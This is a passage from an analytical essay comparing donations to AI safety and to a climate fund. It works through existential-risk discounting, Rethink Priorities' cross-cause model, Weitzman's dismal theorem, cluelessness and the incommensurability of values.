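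Thorstad applies his point about cumulative risk to a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10^16 lives, and concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that humanity has to survive ten million centuries to get that benefit. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century, roughly 100,000 times higher. A grant made today might lower the risk this century, but is unlikely to do much about the risk a million years from now.

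The objection about background risk is that people saved from one catastrophe may soon die in another. *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, shows this with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r:

expected value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

value of removing one basis point of this century's risk = 0.0001 × v ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. With 10 billion people living to 100 in each century, reducing the risk by one basis point saves five million lives. If the risk is 1% per century, the same reduction saves 100 million. Constant risk works like a discount rate, and 1% per century is almost exactly 0.01% a year, the discount rate at which a one-basis-point reduction was worth $100 trillion.

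If existential risk stays high, each basis point of risk removed is worth less. Halving the risk this century from 20% to 10% is worth no more than halving it from 2% to 1%, although it removes ten times as many basis points. This runs against the common argument that existential risk deserves more money because it is high.

Thorstad applies both objections to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and that $250 billion would cut the biological risk by 1%. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Adding a 20% total risk in every century raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers only this century's risk, the cost becomes $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

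The population objection is that people may not choose to fill the space available. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and many others are following. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At most 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Including everyone now alive, up to 38 billion lives are at stake, so a basis point is worth up to 3.8 million lives, compared with 100 trillion in Grilo's future.

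### The "time of perils" reply

The usual reply is that the risk may be high now but won't stay high. On this view, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when it has dangerous technologies but hasn't yet learned to control them. If it survives, it may be safe for a very long time.

*High risk, low reward* includes a model of this. The table below converts its results into lives per basis point, assuming 10 billion people living to 100 in each century and a 20% risk per century while the danger lasts.

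| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 million | 18 million | 5 million |
| 0.1% | 800 million | 140 million | 5 million |
| 0.01% | 8 billion | 1.3 billion | 5 million |

A basis point is worth billions of lives only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive it, so later safety adds almost nothing to that value.

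Thorstad doubts that both conditions will hold. New technologies created today's danger, and future ones may be even more powerful. One hopeful argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. Thorstad replies that this argument assumes governments spend sensibly, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. He leaves open the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period by controlling the other risks.

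*Extinction risk and longtermism* takes up that argument. It distinguishes dangers that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids, from dangers that come with a single transition. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be such a transition, and a friendly system could then prevent other catastrophes. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% to 10%. It also argues that the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, is far too pessimistic in assuming a constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

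Even a small chance of lasting safety has a large effect. A commenter on Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts, proposes a model with a 10% risk in each of ten centuries and a one-in-a-million risk per century after that. With a billion people alive at a time, as in Bostrom's example, a basis point is worth about 39 billion lives. The commenter gives this model only a 5% chance of being right, which still leaves about two billion. That is some 2,400 times the value of a basis point to people alive today. (The commenter's own total is between three and four times higher, but the inputs don't support it.)

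Ord makes a similar reply in the forum comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He says Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will fall far enough, whether or not the grant causes the fall. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. If humanity has a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, that chance alone adds 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Ord argues on the same grounds that a chance of permanent population decline wouldn't change the expected value much.

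Ord's reply refutes the claim that the expected future is small. For the expected future to fall below 7.5 trillion lives, a donor would have to give Grilo's future less than about a 1 in 130,000 chance, and nobody can justify that much confidence about the distant future. But his reply also implies that almost all of the value comes from unlikely futures, and Ord suggests that Thorstad would do better to question the use of expected value in such cases.

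The next table shows what these disagreements mean for our donor. It uses Denkenberger's median for AI safety, $2 per tonne and a total climate risk of one basis point.

| Assumption about the future | Lives per basis point | AI safety's lead in lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 800,000 | 32 times |
| 30 billion more people are born | 3.8 million | 150 times |
| Constant risk of 20% per century | 5 million | 200 times |
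| Constant risk of 1% per century | 100 million | 3,500 times |
| Two centuries of danger, then 0.01% per century | 8 billion | 27,000 times |
| 10^18 lives | 100 trillion | 30,000 times |

Thorstad's arguments can therefore cut AI safety's lead by a factor of about 200, from 30,000 to 150, but they don't reverse it. The value of a basis point varies far more, by a factor of more than 100 million. That variation matters most when the donor compares AI safety with something that doesn't reduce existential risk, such as bed nets.

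The 150-fold lead depends on the population fully recovering from ordinary climate deaths, which it may not do. A war or famine could permanently reduce the number of future people, according to *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025), which Thorstad cites. The loss might be within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. If every death removed the same share of future births, saving a person from heat would also save their descendants, and AI safety's lead would fall back to 32-fold. That is an extreme case, because heat mostly kills old people, who won't have more children.

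### Possible people and suffering

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. On many of these views, preventing the birth of happy people harms nobody, so extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. The calculation then leaves out the 10^18 future lives and counts only present ones.

These views differ over the victims of climate change who haven't been born yet. The difficulty is the non-identity problem. In a lecture, Broome (2024), a moral philosopher, imagines a woman, Sarah, living a poor life 150 years from now because we let climate change continue. Cutting emissions would have changed how people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so Sarah would never have been born. If her life is worth living, our emissions haven't made her worse off, even though she seems to have a complaint against us.

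A donor who counts only existing people leaves out future generations and also any climate deaths among people not yet born. If those are half of all climate deaths, AI safety's lead doubles from 32 times to 64 times. A donor could instead count harm to anyone who will in fact live, while giving no value to creating extra people. All the climate deaths then count, and the lead stays at 32 times. It is hard to find a person-affecting view that favours the climate fund at these prices, though such views make the result much more sensitive to the price of AI safety.

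Giving possible people a small weight can favor AI safety, just as giving them full weight does. If a possible future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, the future Grilo estimates is still worth 10^15 present lives, and AI safety leads climate by a factor of nearly 30,000.

Other donors give more weight to suffering than to lost happiness. Suppose the future contains ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. A donor who weighs the two equally would want humanity to survive, but one who counts suffering 20 times as heavily would consider this future worse than an empty one. For the second donor, reducing extinction risk has negative value, leaving aside the harm extinction would do to people alive now. Including animals could shift the balance in either direction, since human survival might prolong factory farming for many centuries or lead to its abolition.

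For suffering-focused donors, the value of removing a basis point of existential risk depends on the kind of catastrophe. Many definitions of existential catastrophe include both an AI catastrophe that kills everyone and one that leaves people or digital minds in lasting misery. For these donors, a project that removes 0.1 basis points of the second risk could be worth more than one that removes 4 basis points of the first. The cost estimates for AI safety don't separate the two risks, so these donors can't use them to choose between the funds. The climate fund's ordinary benefits are easier to judge, because less hunger and illness means less suffering whatever happens to humanity later.

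### Emissions as a debt

On all these views, the donation is a way to do good. In *The public and private morality of climate change*, Broome (2013) argues that individuals also have a duty of justice regarding their own emissions. A duty of justice is owed to particular people, while a duty of goodness is to make the world better. Emitting greenhouse gas harms others, so a person who emits does an injustice unless they offset the emissions.

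*Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All-Things-Considered?* explains that, for Broome, this duty applies even if the person could do more good by spending the money differently. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window still owes the neighbour a new one, even if they give the money to a better cause instead. The exchange rate between tonnes and basis points therefore doesn't change the duty, however favourable it is to AI safety.

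The duty covers only our donor's own emissions. By Bressler's figures, an average American emits about 1,270 tonnes in a lifetime, enough to cause about 0.3 deaths by 2100. Averting that much through the climate fund at $2 per tonne would cost about $2,500, leaving $97,500 for whichever fund does more good. Direct cuts at $100 per tonne would cost $127,000, more than the whole donation.

The cheaper option may not satisfy the duty. Broome wants people to cancel the harm they do, but the $2 figure is an average over many advocacy grants, most of which may avert nothing. A gamble is an odd way to meet that duty, even if its expected value is good, though direct offsets can fail too.

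Critics also question whether offsetting helps the people harmed by the donor's emissions. A tonne emitted in one place and a tonne averted in another may affect the weather differently, so the offset probably protects different people. If so, offsetting looks more like ordinary charity, and the donor might as well choose the most effective charity. In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson accepts that offsets probably move harm from some people to others, but argues that this is unavoidable and need not be unjust. This is a reasonable argument that people may offset, but a less convincing one that they must when the same money could save more lives.

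Broome thinks the effects of government climate policy on future people are a matter of goodness rather than justice. A person can't claim that a government wronged her by failing to cut emissions if the cuts would have prevented her birth. A government could then weigh these effects against the benefits of AI safety. Bou-Habib, in *Climate Matters for Future People*, objects that this gives the effects too little importance. If governments owe future people protection as a matter of justice, they can't drop climate policy just because AI safety removes more risk per dollar.

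## What extreme uncertainty does to the comparison

The comparisons so far count a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives as equal to saving a thousand lives for certain. A donor may dislike that gamble, or may doubt that anyone can estimate such small chances. Either view can change which fund ranks first, even if every other input stays the same. Rethink Priorities' 2026 cross-cause model lets users test this, and its published example includes an AI safety fund.

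### How the model scores a fund

The model starts with thousands to millions of simulations of what each fund achieves, in units that suit its work. The user's risk profile reduces them to one number for each effect in each time period, and the score for an effect is then:

score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (effect in the period × discount factor for the period)

A fund's score is the sum over its effects. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example, with data from March 2026, of a hypothetical user who cares only about humans and weights a year of life at 1 and a year of doubled income at 0.3. The discount factor falls from 1 for the first five years to 0.1 after 500 years.

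GiveWell's fund, which supports global health programmes, has 90% of its life-saving effect within five years. Its life-saving effect contributes about 12,900 points after discounting, and gains in health and income raise the total to 20,024. Extinction-risk funds can have effects of around 10^32 years of life after year 500, because the model includes the generations who would exist if humanity survived. A discount factor of 0.1 would still leave around 10^31 years.

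The model then allocates the budget in small steps, each going to the fund with the highest score at that point. A fund's score falls as it receives more money. With $100 million and plain averaging, a biosecurity fund called Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and Longview Philanthropy's nuclear weapons fund gets $40 million. Longview's AI fund gets nothing because its score starts about ten times lower.

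Rethink Priorities already uses the model to give away money, and Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first round of more than $700,000. The model has changed since March. In the version that Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* described in November, users set their distrust of extreme estimates separately from their dislike of gambling. They also choose a "wash-out" factor, for effects that may fade over time, and a multiplier for how AI progress might change each fund's effectiveness. At the launch in May, Rethink Priorities instead cut the scores of all funds outside AI by a flat 40%, a figure based on informal conversations with researchers.

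The model still had no climate fund in mid-November 2026. Rethink Priorities was checking whether existing climate funds meet its requirements for quality and data, and planned to explore the area over the next few months, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. It had expected its comparison of climate with global health to supply the conversion, but that comparison is contested. In a comment on *New research climate mitigation is overlooked by EA*, the manager of Founders Pledge's climate fund called the comparison's emissions assumptions extremely pessimistic. He objected to median emissions of nearly 20 billion tonnes a year in 2100 and to high emissions continuing well into the 23rd century. His objection carries some weight because it goes against his own interest in a high estimate of climate damage.

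### Why the AI fund's score turns negative

In the published example, the user switches from plain averaging to an "upside-sceptical" profile and changes nothing else. This profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. The weight then falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th.

| Fund | Plain averaging | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
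| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score falls by only 1%, because its best outcomes are not much better than its typical ones. The AI fund's score goes from enormously good to enormously bad.

The two scores imply that the outcomes the profile discards add about 2.8 × 10^31 to the AI fund's plain average, and that all the others subtract about 2.7 × 10^31. The positive score is a small difference between two huge numbers, and it would be zero even with plain averaging if the best outcomes were 4% less valuable. The AI fund's best outcomes add more than twice as much as Sentinel Bio's, but its other outcomes subtract about 50 times as much, so it ranks lower from the start.

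A project can get a negative score even when its most likely outcome is no effect, although Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by saying that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. Suppose a project prevents extinction in 20 of 1,000 simulations, causes it in 15 and does nothing in the other 965. If preventing extinction counts as +100 and causing it as −100, the average is +0.5. Dropping the best 25 simulations removes every success and lowers the average to about −1.5.

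The sign flips in this example because the profile drops only the best simulations. Dropping the worst 25 as well would leave an average of zero. The result also depends on the cut-off. If the project succeeded in 50 simulations instead of 20, dropping the best 25 would leave a positive average. Rethink Priorities describes its 2.5% threshold as a judgement call.

Trimming only the top makes sense for a donor who thinks people exaggerate the benefits of their work more than its dangers. It makes less sense for a donor who distrusts all extreme numbers, since −2.71 × 10^31 is as extreme as the score it replaces.

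Even the sign of the plain average may be unreliable. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that the expected value of existential risk work in an earlier model switched between positive and negative across runs of 150,000 simulations each. The results became stable only after billions of simulations. That model also assumed that its inputs were independent. If safety projects tend to backfire in the futures where humanity would otherwise have spread fastest through space, their expected value could be hugely negative.

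For our donor, this profile could put the climate fund ahead. Its ordinary benefits would probably keep almost as much of their value as GiveWell's. If the cost per tonne is lognormal with a 95% range of $0.50 to $3.50, the best 2.5% of cases account for about 7% of the average, compared with 84% in Grilo's 2022 model. But a user who counts extinction for the AI fund should count it for the climate fund too. The far future would then far outweigh ordinary deaths for both funds, and whether the climate fund's value was positive or negative would depend on how often its grants raise emissions by mistake.

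### A fifth of the budget or all of it

A donor who can't decide between the two profiles might put 80% credence in the sceptical one and 20% in plain averaging. The model treats each as a separate "worldview", a set of moral weights, discounts and attitudes to risk. The result depends on how the donor combines the two.

One method splits the budget between worldviews in proportion to the credence in each. $8 million of a $10 million budget goes to GiveWell, the sceptical worldview's top choice, and $2 million goes to Sentinel Bio.

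Another method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages the scores and gives everything to the winner:

Sentinel Bio: 0.2 × (1.12 × 10^31) − 0.8 × (5.18 × 10^29) = about 1.8 × 10^30

GiveWell: 0.2 × 20,024 + 0.8 × 19,796 = about 19,800

Sentinel Bio now gets all $10 million. It would do so at any credence in plain averaging above about 4.4%.

The same method would give the AI fund nothing. Its average score is about −2.1 × 10^31, and a donor would need more than 96% credence in plain averaging for it to beat GiveWell. Averaging scores gives the most influence to whichever worldview produces the largest numbers, positive or negative. For the AI fund those numbers are negative, so the method doesn't always favour the more ambitious cause. If the climate fund's score were small and positive like GiveWell's, our donor would give AI safety $20,000 of the $100,000 under the first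 method and nothing under the second.

Splitting the money isn't a fair compromise for a donor who takes the scores literally. On the sceptical scores, a dollar to Sentinel Bio does about 10^25 times as much harm as a dollar to GiveWell does good, so anyone who believed those scores would object to giving Sentinel Bio even a cent. Splitting in proportion to credence is reasonable only if the donor relies on each worldview's ranking and ignores the size of its scores.

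Rethink Priorities also uses bargaining methods, which treat worldviews like delegates negotiating a budget. It had nine methods at launch and six by November. The final allocation is an average of the methods' recommendations, weighted by its credence in each method. With equal credence in the two methods above, Sentinel Bio would get $6 million and GiveWell $4 million. Averaging prevents any one method from deciding the whole allocation, but it is itself a method, and somebody has to choose the weights. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* says that aggregation methods "profoundly disagree" even when the beliefs and facts are the same.

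### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The upside-sceptical profile excludes extreme outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that economists studying climate damage should include them, because they may account for most of the expected loss.

He argues that people can learn little from limited past data about events far outside their experience, so they are unsure about both the outcome and how widely the possible outcomes spread. Uncertainty about the spread produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

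Climate feedbacks show how this can happen. In a standard formula, the warming from doubling carbon dioxide depends on the strength of feedbacks, g:

warming = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g)

If g is 0.88, doubling carbon dioxide causes 10°C of warming. Weitzman added 0.067 to g for greenhouse gases that warming releases from thawing soils and other natural stores, which raises the warming to 22.6°C. He assumed a 5% chance that doubling would eventually cause more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and admitted that these were extremely crude guesses. They now look much too high, because the IPCC gives a 95% chance that warming without those releases is below 5°C, and adding 0.067 to the g that produces 5°C raises the warming to only about 7°C.

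The second half of the argument concerns how bad an extreme outcome would be. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), a simplified version uses two power laws for very low levels of consumption, c:

probability density of c is proportional to c^k

utility is proportional to −c^(1 − α)

expected loss is finite only if k + 2 − α is greater than zero

Here α measures how strongly people dislike risk, and a lower k means a fatter tail. If α is 3.5 and k is 1, falling to a tenth of any very low level is 100 times less likely than falling to that level, but about 316 times worse. Each further tenfold fall therefore adds about three times as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, each further tenfold fall is about 316 times less likely and only about 32 times worse, so the total is finite.

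Nordhaus raised several objections to the first result, which he called the Dismal Theorem, after Weitzman's own term. He argued that an infinite loss implies absurd choices. If spending $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid, society would have to spend it even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He also pointed out that the theorem leaves out what policy can do. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much anyone spends on asteroid defence, however much damage they would do. Finally, he argued that evidence about ancient climates puts an upper limit on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, and that the distribution of past economic disasters doesn't have a fat enough tail to make the expected loss infinite.

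Weitzman avoided an infinite result by capping the loss, using something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. Nordhaus is more convincing on infinite losses, but he accepts that extreme events sometimes matter enormously. Weitzman is still right on the more limited point that a simulation can miss most of the expected loss if it doesn't extend far enough into the tail.

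The theorem applies to AI at least as well as to climate. It requires only that the possible loss be unlimited and that there be too little evidence to rule out the extremes. AI has no equivalent of the ancient climate record to help rule them out. A donor who thinks the expected loss from climate change is infinite should therefore allow that the expected loss from AI may be infinite too, and two infinite losses can't be ranked. The wealth AI might create would not offset such a loss, because utility in this formula has an upper limit when α is above 1.

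If extinction is the worst possible loss, losses from both causes have the same cap. The comparison then depends again on how many basis points of extinction risk a dollar removes, and fat tails give climate no separate advantage. Fat tails affect a grant's value only if the grant makes the worst outcomes less likely. A donor can accept Weitzman's view of the danger and still doubt the most optimistic estimates of how much a grant can reduce it.

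### When nobody knows the sign

Every donation has side effects that nobody can foresee, such as changing which children are born. If there is no reason to expect them to do more good than harm, a donor can treat them as cancelling out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are specific reasons to expect good, specific reasons to expect harm, and no clear way to weigh them.

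Climate work may face this problem. Comments on *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* suggest that warming could make a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight, less severe. Farms that started out warmer could cool further before their crops failed. If nuclear winter poses 10 basis points of existential risk and this century's warming would remove a tenth of that, that reduction would cancel out one basis point of existential risk from climate change. But warming could also make nuclear war more likely, for example between India and Pakistan. The climate fund's effect on existential risk might therefore be positive, zero or negative, though the fund would still prevent deaths from heat and air pollution.

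For AI safety, the equivalent worry is that the work speeds up AI, since more reliable products bring in money for building more powerful systems. Suppose each year of delay lowers existential risk by 50 basis points because people have longer to prepare. A billion dollars of safety work that brought powerful AI forward by one month would then add about 4 basis points of risk, enough to cancel its benefit at Denkenberger's median. But better safety methods might be available when they are most needed, and capable AI might remove other dangers sooner. A commenter on the launch of Rethink Priorities' fund noted that people still hotly debate whether AI risk work has done good or harm so far.

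Rethink Priorities lets each worldview give less weight, or none, to effects when it is a guess whether they are good or bad. According to Duffy, one of its researchers, 5 of the 14 worldviews behind the fund's own allocation give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Together, those five had 30% of the credence.

If our donor ignores the distant future, the comparison is close to the one for people alive today, in which AI safety leads by a factor of about 32. But this doesn't remove the doubt about speeding up AI. The user sets cluelessness factors by time period, and if powerful AI is only a few years away, both the good and the harm from safety work fall in the earliest periods. A time limit removes much more of the doubt about climate, because its possible links to extinction are mostly further in the future.

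The model isn't entirely consistent in how it treats effects that could be good or bad. Duffy explained that it leaves out how farming reforms affect soil animals partly because nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad. It includes the distant effects of extinction-risk work partly because people in the field agree that extinction would be bad, but that agreement doesn't show whether a particular grant makes extinction less likely.

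### Pulling noisy estimates towards a prior

A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimated effectiveness will tend to overestimate it, even if each individual estimate is unbiased. This bias grows with the uncertainty of the estimates. Suppose 20 charities are equally good, and estimates of their effectiveness are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The best-looking charity will usually appear nearly 70 times as good as it is, because its estimate is the one with the largest upward error.

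The standard correction combines each estimate with a prior, which is what the donor would have expected before seeing it:

corrected value = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = variance of the prior ÷ (variance of the prior + variance of the error)

A precise estimate has a w near 1 and hardly changes, while a very noisy one has a w near 0 and ends up close to the prior. When estimates span many orders of magnitude, the calculation works better on their logarithms.

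For people alive today, the estimates were ten lives saved per $100,000 for the climate fund and 320 for AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the climate estimate is typically off by a factor of three and the AI estimate by a factor of 30. Suppose also that the donor expects a typical charity to save one life per $100,000, with a typical spread of a factor of ten either way.

| Measure | Climate fund, lives | AI safety, lives | AI safety's lead |
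|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10 | 320 | 32 times |
| Mean without a prior | 18 | 104,000 | 5,700 times |
| Median with the prior | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.9 times |
| Mean with the prior | 11 | 38 | 3.5 times |

Without a prior, AI safety's greater uncertainty raises its mean, because the mean includes a small chance that the true figure is thousands of times higher. The prior makes such high figures much less likely. With it, AI safety's mean drops from 5,700 times the climate fund's to 3.5 times, and its median falls slightly below the fund's.

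The correction depends on the donor's prior. If the donor thinks charities typically vary by a factor of 100 either way, the corrected means are about 1,800 lives for AI safety and 16 for the climate fund, a ratio of more than 100. Supporters of AI safety can reasonably say that ordinary charities are the wrong comparison for a new field that may affect everyone alive. Sceptics can reply that causes promising extraordinary results have usually delivered less. Past results can't settle this, since nobody has measured how much AI risk any charity has removed.

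Duffy has suggested adding this kind of correction to Rethink Priorities' model, with a different discount for each future year, because an estimate for the millionth year deserves less trust than one for the 501st. The effect could be large. Suppose the prior for each century's benefit has a mean of zero, and the error's variance equals the prior's after one century and grows by that amount every century. A million years of equally valuable centuries would then count as only about nine centuries. With 10 billion people living to 100 in each century, the value of a basis point would fall from 10 billion lives to about 9 million, and AI safety's lead would fall from about 28,000 times to about 350.

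## The case for and against converting at all

Depending on the inputs and on what counts, AI safety has come out anywhere from slightly worse than the climate fund to about 40 million times as cost-effective. A donor who sees that spread might reasonably ask why anyone converts tonnes into basis points at all. The usual defence is a short argument:

1. A limited budget forces a choice between climate and AI safety.
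2. Any choice implies an exchange rate between tonnes and basis points.
3. Other people can check a stated rate, but not an unstated one.
4. So the donor should state the rate.

Rethink Priorities defends its cross-cause model similarly. Its researchers argue that donors already make these trade-offs, if only implicitly, and see little reason to think that an unstated model is better than an explicit one.

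### Money that can't move

The argument assumes that the money could go to either cause. Our donor's money could, but much of the money Founders Pledge advises on could not, as two of its staff explained in comments on *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund*. One of them, Ackva, agreed that climate work isn't the best way to reduce existential risk. When people ask him how to divide money or careers between climate and work on the long-term future, he nudges them away from climate. The fund exists to make the best use of money that people will give only to climate.

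Matt Lerner, the research director, agreed. Founders Pledge then had 1,700 members, many of whom care about particular causes, and he said that without its advice their money would not reach effective charities. He thinks donors misspend most climate philanthropy, so moving it to better climate charities does a lot of good. It also builds trust with members who may later listen to advice about AI risk. Directing money like this only requires comparing climate charities with each other, and a cost per tonne or a ranking is enough for that.

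This objection holds only if the climate fund takes very little money from AI safety, and how little depends on the exchange rate. For people alive today, a dollar to AI safety saves about 32 times as many lives as a dollar to the climate fund, by Denkenberger's median estimate. If one in 32 of the fund's dollars, or about 3%, would otherwise have gone to AI safety, the loss cancels the fund's benefit. If only existential risk counts, the break-even point is one dollar in 30,000. Ackva said his team is careful not to attract money from causes it ranks higher, but neither he nor Lerner estimated how much it attracts anyway.

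By the same ratio, members would roughly double the number of lives they save if they moved 3% of their climate giving to AI safety. Founders Pledge can therefore choose climate grants without a conversion, but it needs at least a rough one to decide how hard to press its members to switch.

### What a choice reveals

A single choice doesn't reveal an exchange rate. Our donor's $100,000 averts 50,000 tonnes through the climate fund at $2 per tonne, or removes 0.0004 basis points through AI safety at Denkenberger's median:

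50,000 tonnes ÷ 0.0004 basis points = 125 million tonnes per basis point

If a donor believes both figures, picking AI safety implies that they value a basis point at 125 million tonnes or more, and picking the climate fund implies 125 million or less. The choice also reflects the donor's beliefs, since someone who picks the climate fund may value a basis point highly but think that AI safety grants achieve nothing.

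Comparing several grant decisions can reveal a mistake. Suppose a foundation twice chooses between a climate grant and an AI grant of the same cost. The first time, it averts a million tonnes when it could have removed 0.01 basis points of risk. The second time, it removes 0.001 basis points when it could have averted a million tonnes. Reversing both decisions would avert the same million tonnes and remove ten times as much risk. The foundation can see this without knowing the right exchange rate, but only if it writes the numbers down. The case for converting is therefore stronger for a foundation that makes hundreds of grants than for our donor, who is making one.

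### When neither grant is better

Some philosophers deny that a choice has to reflect any exchange rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Its main example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the reasoning behind such cases the small-improvement argument.

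To apply it to our donor, suppose the facts are settled. The climate grant averts 50,000 tonnes and saves ten lives over the coming century, and the AI grant lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 25 million. After careful thought, the donor judges that neither grant is better. The climate fund then finds a way to avert 50,500 tonnes for the same money. The climate grant is now better than it was, but the donor still doesn't think it beats the AI grant.

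If the two grants had been equally good, the extra 500 tonnes would have made the climate grant better. So they weren't equally good, and the donor had already judged that neither was better. An exchange rate is supposed to give the number of tonnes at which the two grants are equal, and for this donor there may be no such number.

Chang offers two examples against the objection that one grant is better and the donor doesn't know which. In the first, a person knows everything relevant to whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to them, and may still find neither better, even if the tea becomes slightly more fragrant. In the second, a hiring committee studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion, and anyone who calls it ignorant has to explain why careful people keep making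 the same mistake.

A real donor comparing climate with AI safety knows far less than that committee. The high end of Denkenberger's range for the cost of a basis point is more than 600 times the low end, so ignorance probably explains most of the hesitation. A donor who knew the facts and cared only about the number of lives saved could compare ten with 320. Incommensurability is a more serious problem for a donor who also cares about different kinds of things, such as justice for the people harmed by emissions and the survival of humanity.

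Even then, some comparisons are easy. A climate grant that averted one tonne would clearly be worse than the AI grant, and one that averted a trillion would clearly be better. Chang argues that the hard cases in between are still comparable, because if the AI grant is comparable with a one-tonne climate grant, adding another tonne can't make the two incomparable, and neither can any tonne after that. She says the options in these hard cases are "on a par", which she treats as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Critics dispute her step-by-step argument. Others, including Broome, think it is merely vague which option is better, just as it is vague exactly when a man becomes bald.

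In practice, each of these theories gives our donor a range of acceptable exchange rates instead of a single one. A range may be enough to make the choice. A donor who would accept any rate from one billion to one trillion tonnes per basis point should still choose AI safety at Denkenberger's median, because the whole range is above 125 million tonnes.

Defenders of conversion rightly reply that the donor has to act anyway, but acting doesn't require an exchange rate. On one theory of rational choice, an option is justified as long as no other option is better, so the donor may pick either grant. Boot (2017) notes that Raz thinks incommensurability is common but doesn't prevent a justified choice. A stricter theory requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other, which would leave the donor with no justified choice. Chang takes a middle position, on which it is enough for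 the options to be on a par.

Repeated choices cause more trouble. Suppose the donor plans to avert 50,000 tonnes, switches to the AI grant, and then switches again to a climate grant that averts only 49,500 tonnes. Each switch seems permissible, but the donor has lost 500 tonnes for nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's answer to this kind of case is that someone who picks the AI grant over 50,000 tonnes has also turned down every smaller climate grant, and should stick to that unless they disown the earlier decision. A foundation with many staff can follow this rule only if it records what it turned down, in units that allow comparison between decisions.

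### Checking a stated rate

The dispute over Rethink Priorities' comparison of climate with global health is an example of how people can check a conversion. In comments on the forum post *New Research*, Ackva said he had spotted the pessimistic emissions assumptions after five minutes with the underlying paper. He thought these assumptions alone probably inflated the social cost of carbon at least fivefold.

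The post's author tried a more optimistic emissions path in an online calculator, and the social cost of carbon fell by only 15%, from $185 to $158. Ackva replied that the calculator's lowest discount rate, 2%, removes more than three-quarters of the weight given to the 22nd century, where he found the assumptions least plausible. The author then pointed out that Rethink Priorities had set only pure time preference to zero. Its method still discounts future losses because people will be richer, so distant damage counts for less than Ackva had supposed.

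They never agreed on the size of the error, but they narrowed the dispute from whether climate work competes with global health to emissions after 2100 and how much weight those emissions deserve. They could do that only because the researchers had published their assumptions.

Explicit models also let people see which inputs matter. Marcus Davis, who worked on the cross-cause model at Rethink Priorities, reported that raising the model's cut for funds outside AI from 40% to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety, so a better estimate of that input would change little.

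Nobody can check the basis points that safety work removes in this way, and the modellers' leanings may matter too. One commenter worried that the team had few global health specialists, even though the model required perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis disputed that description of the team and asked critics to name the assumptions they thought were wrong. The request is fair, but few donors have time to examine hundreds of assumptions. The commenter also noted that no other group was doing this work, so donors can't compare the results with another group's.

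### How Zhang's figures spread

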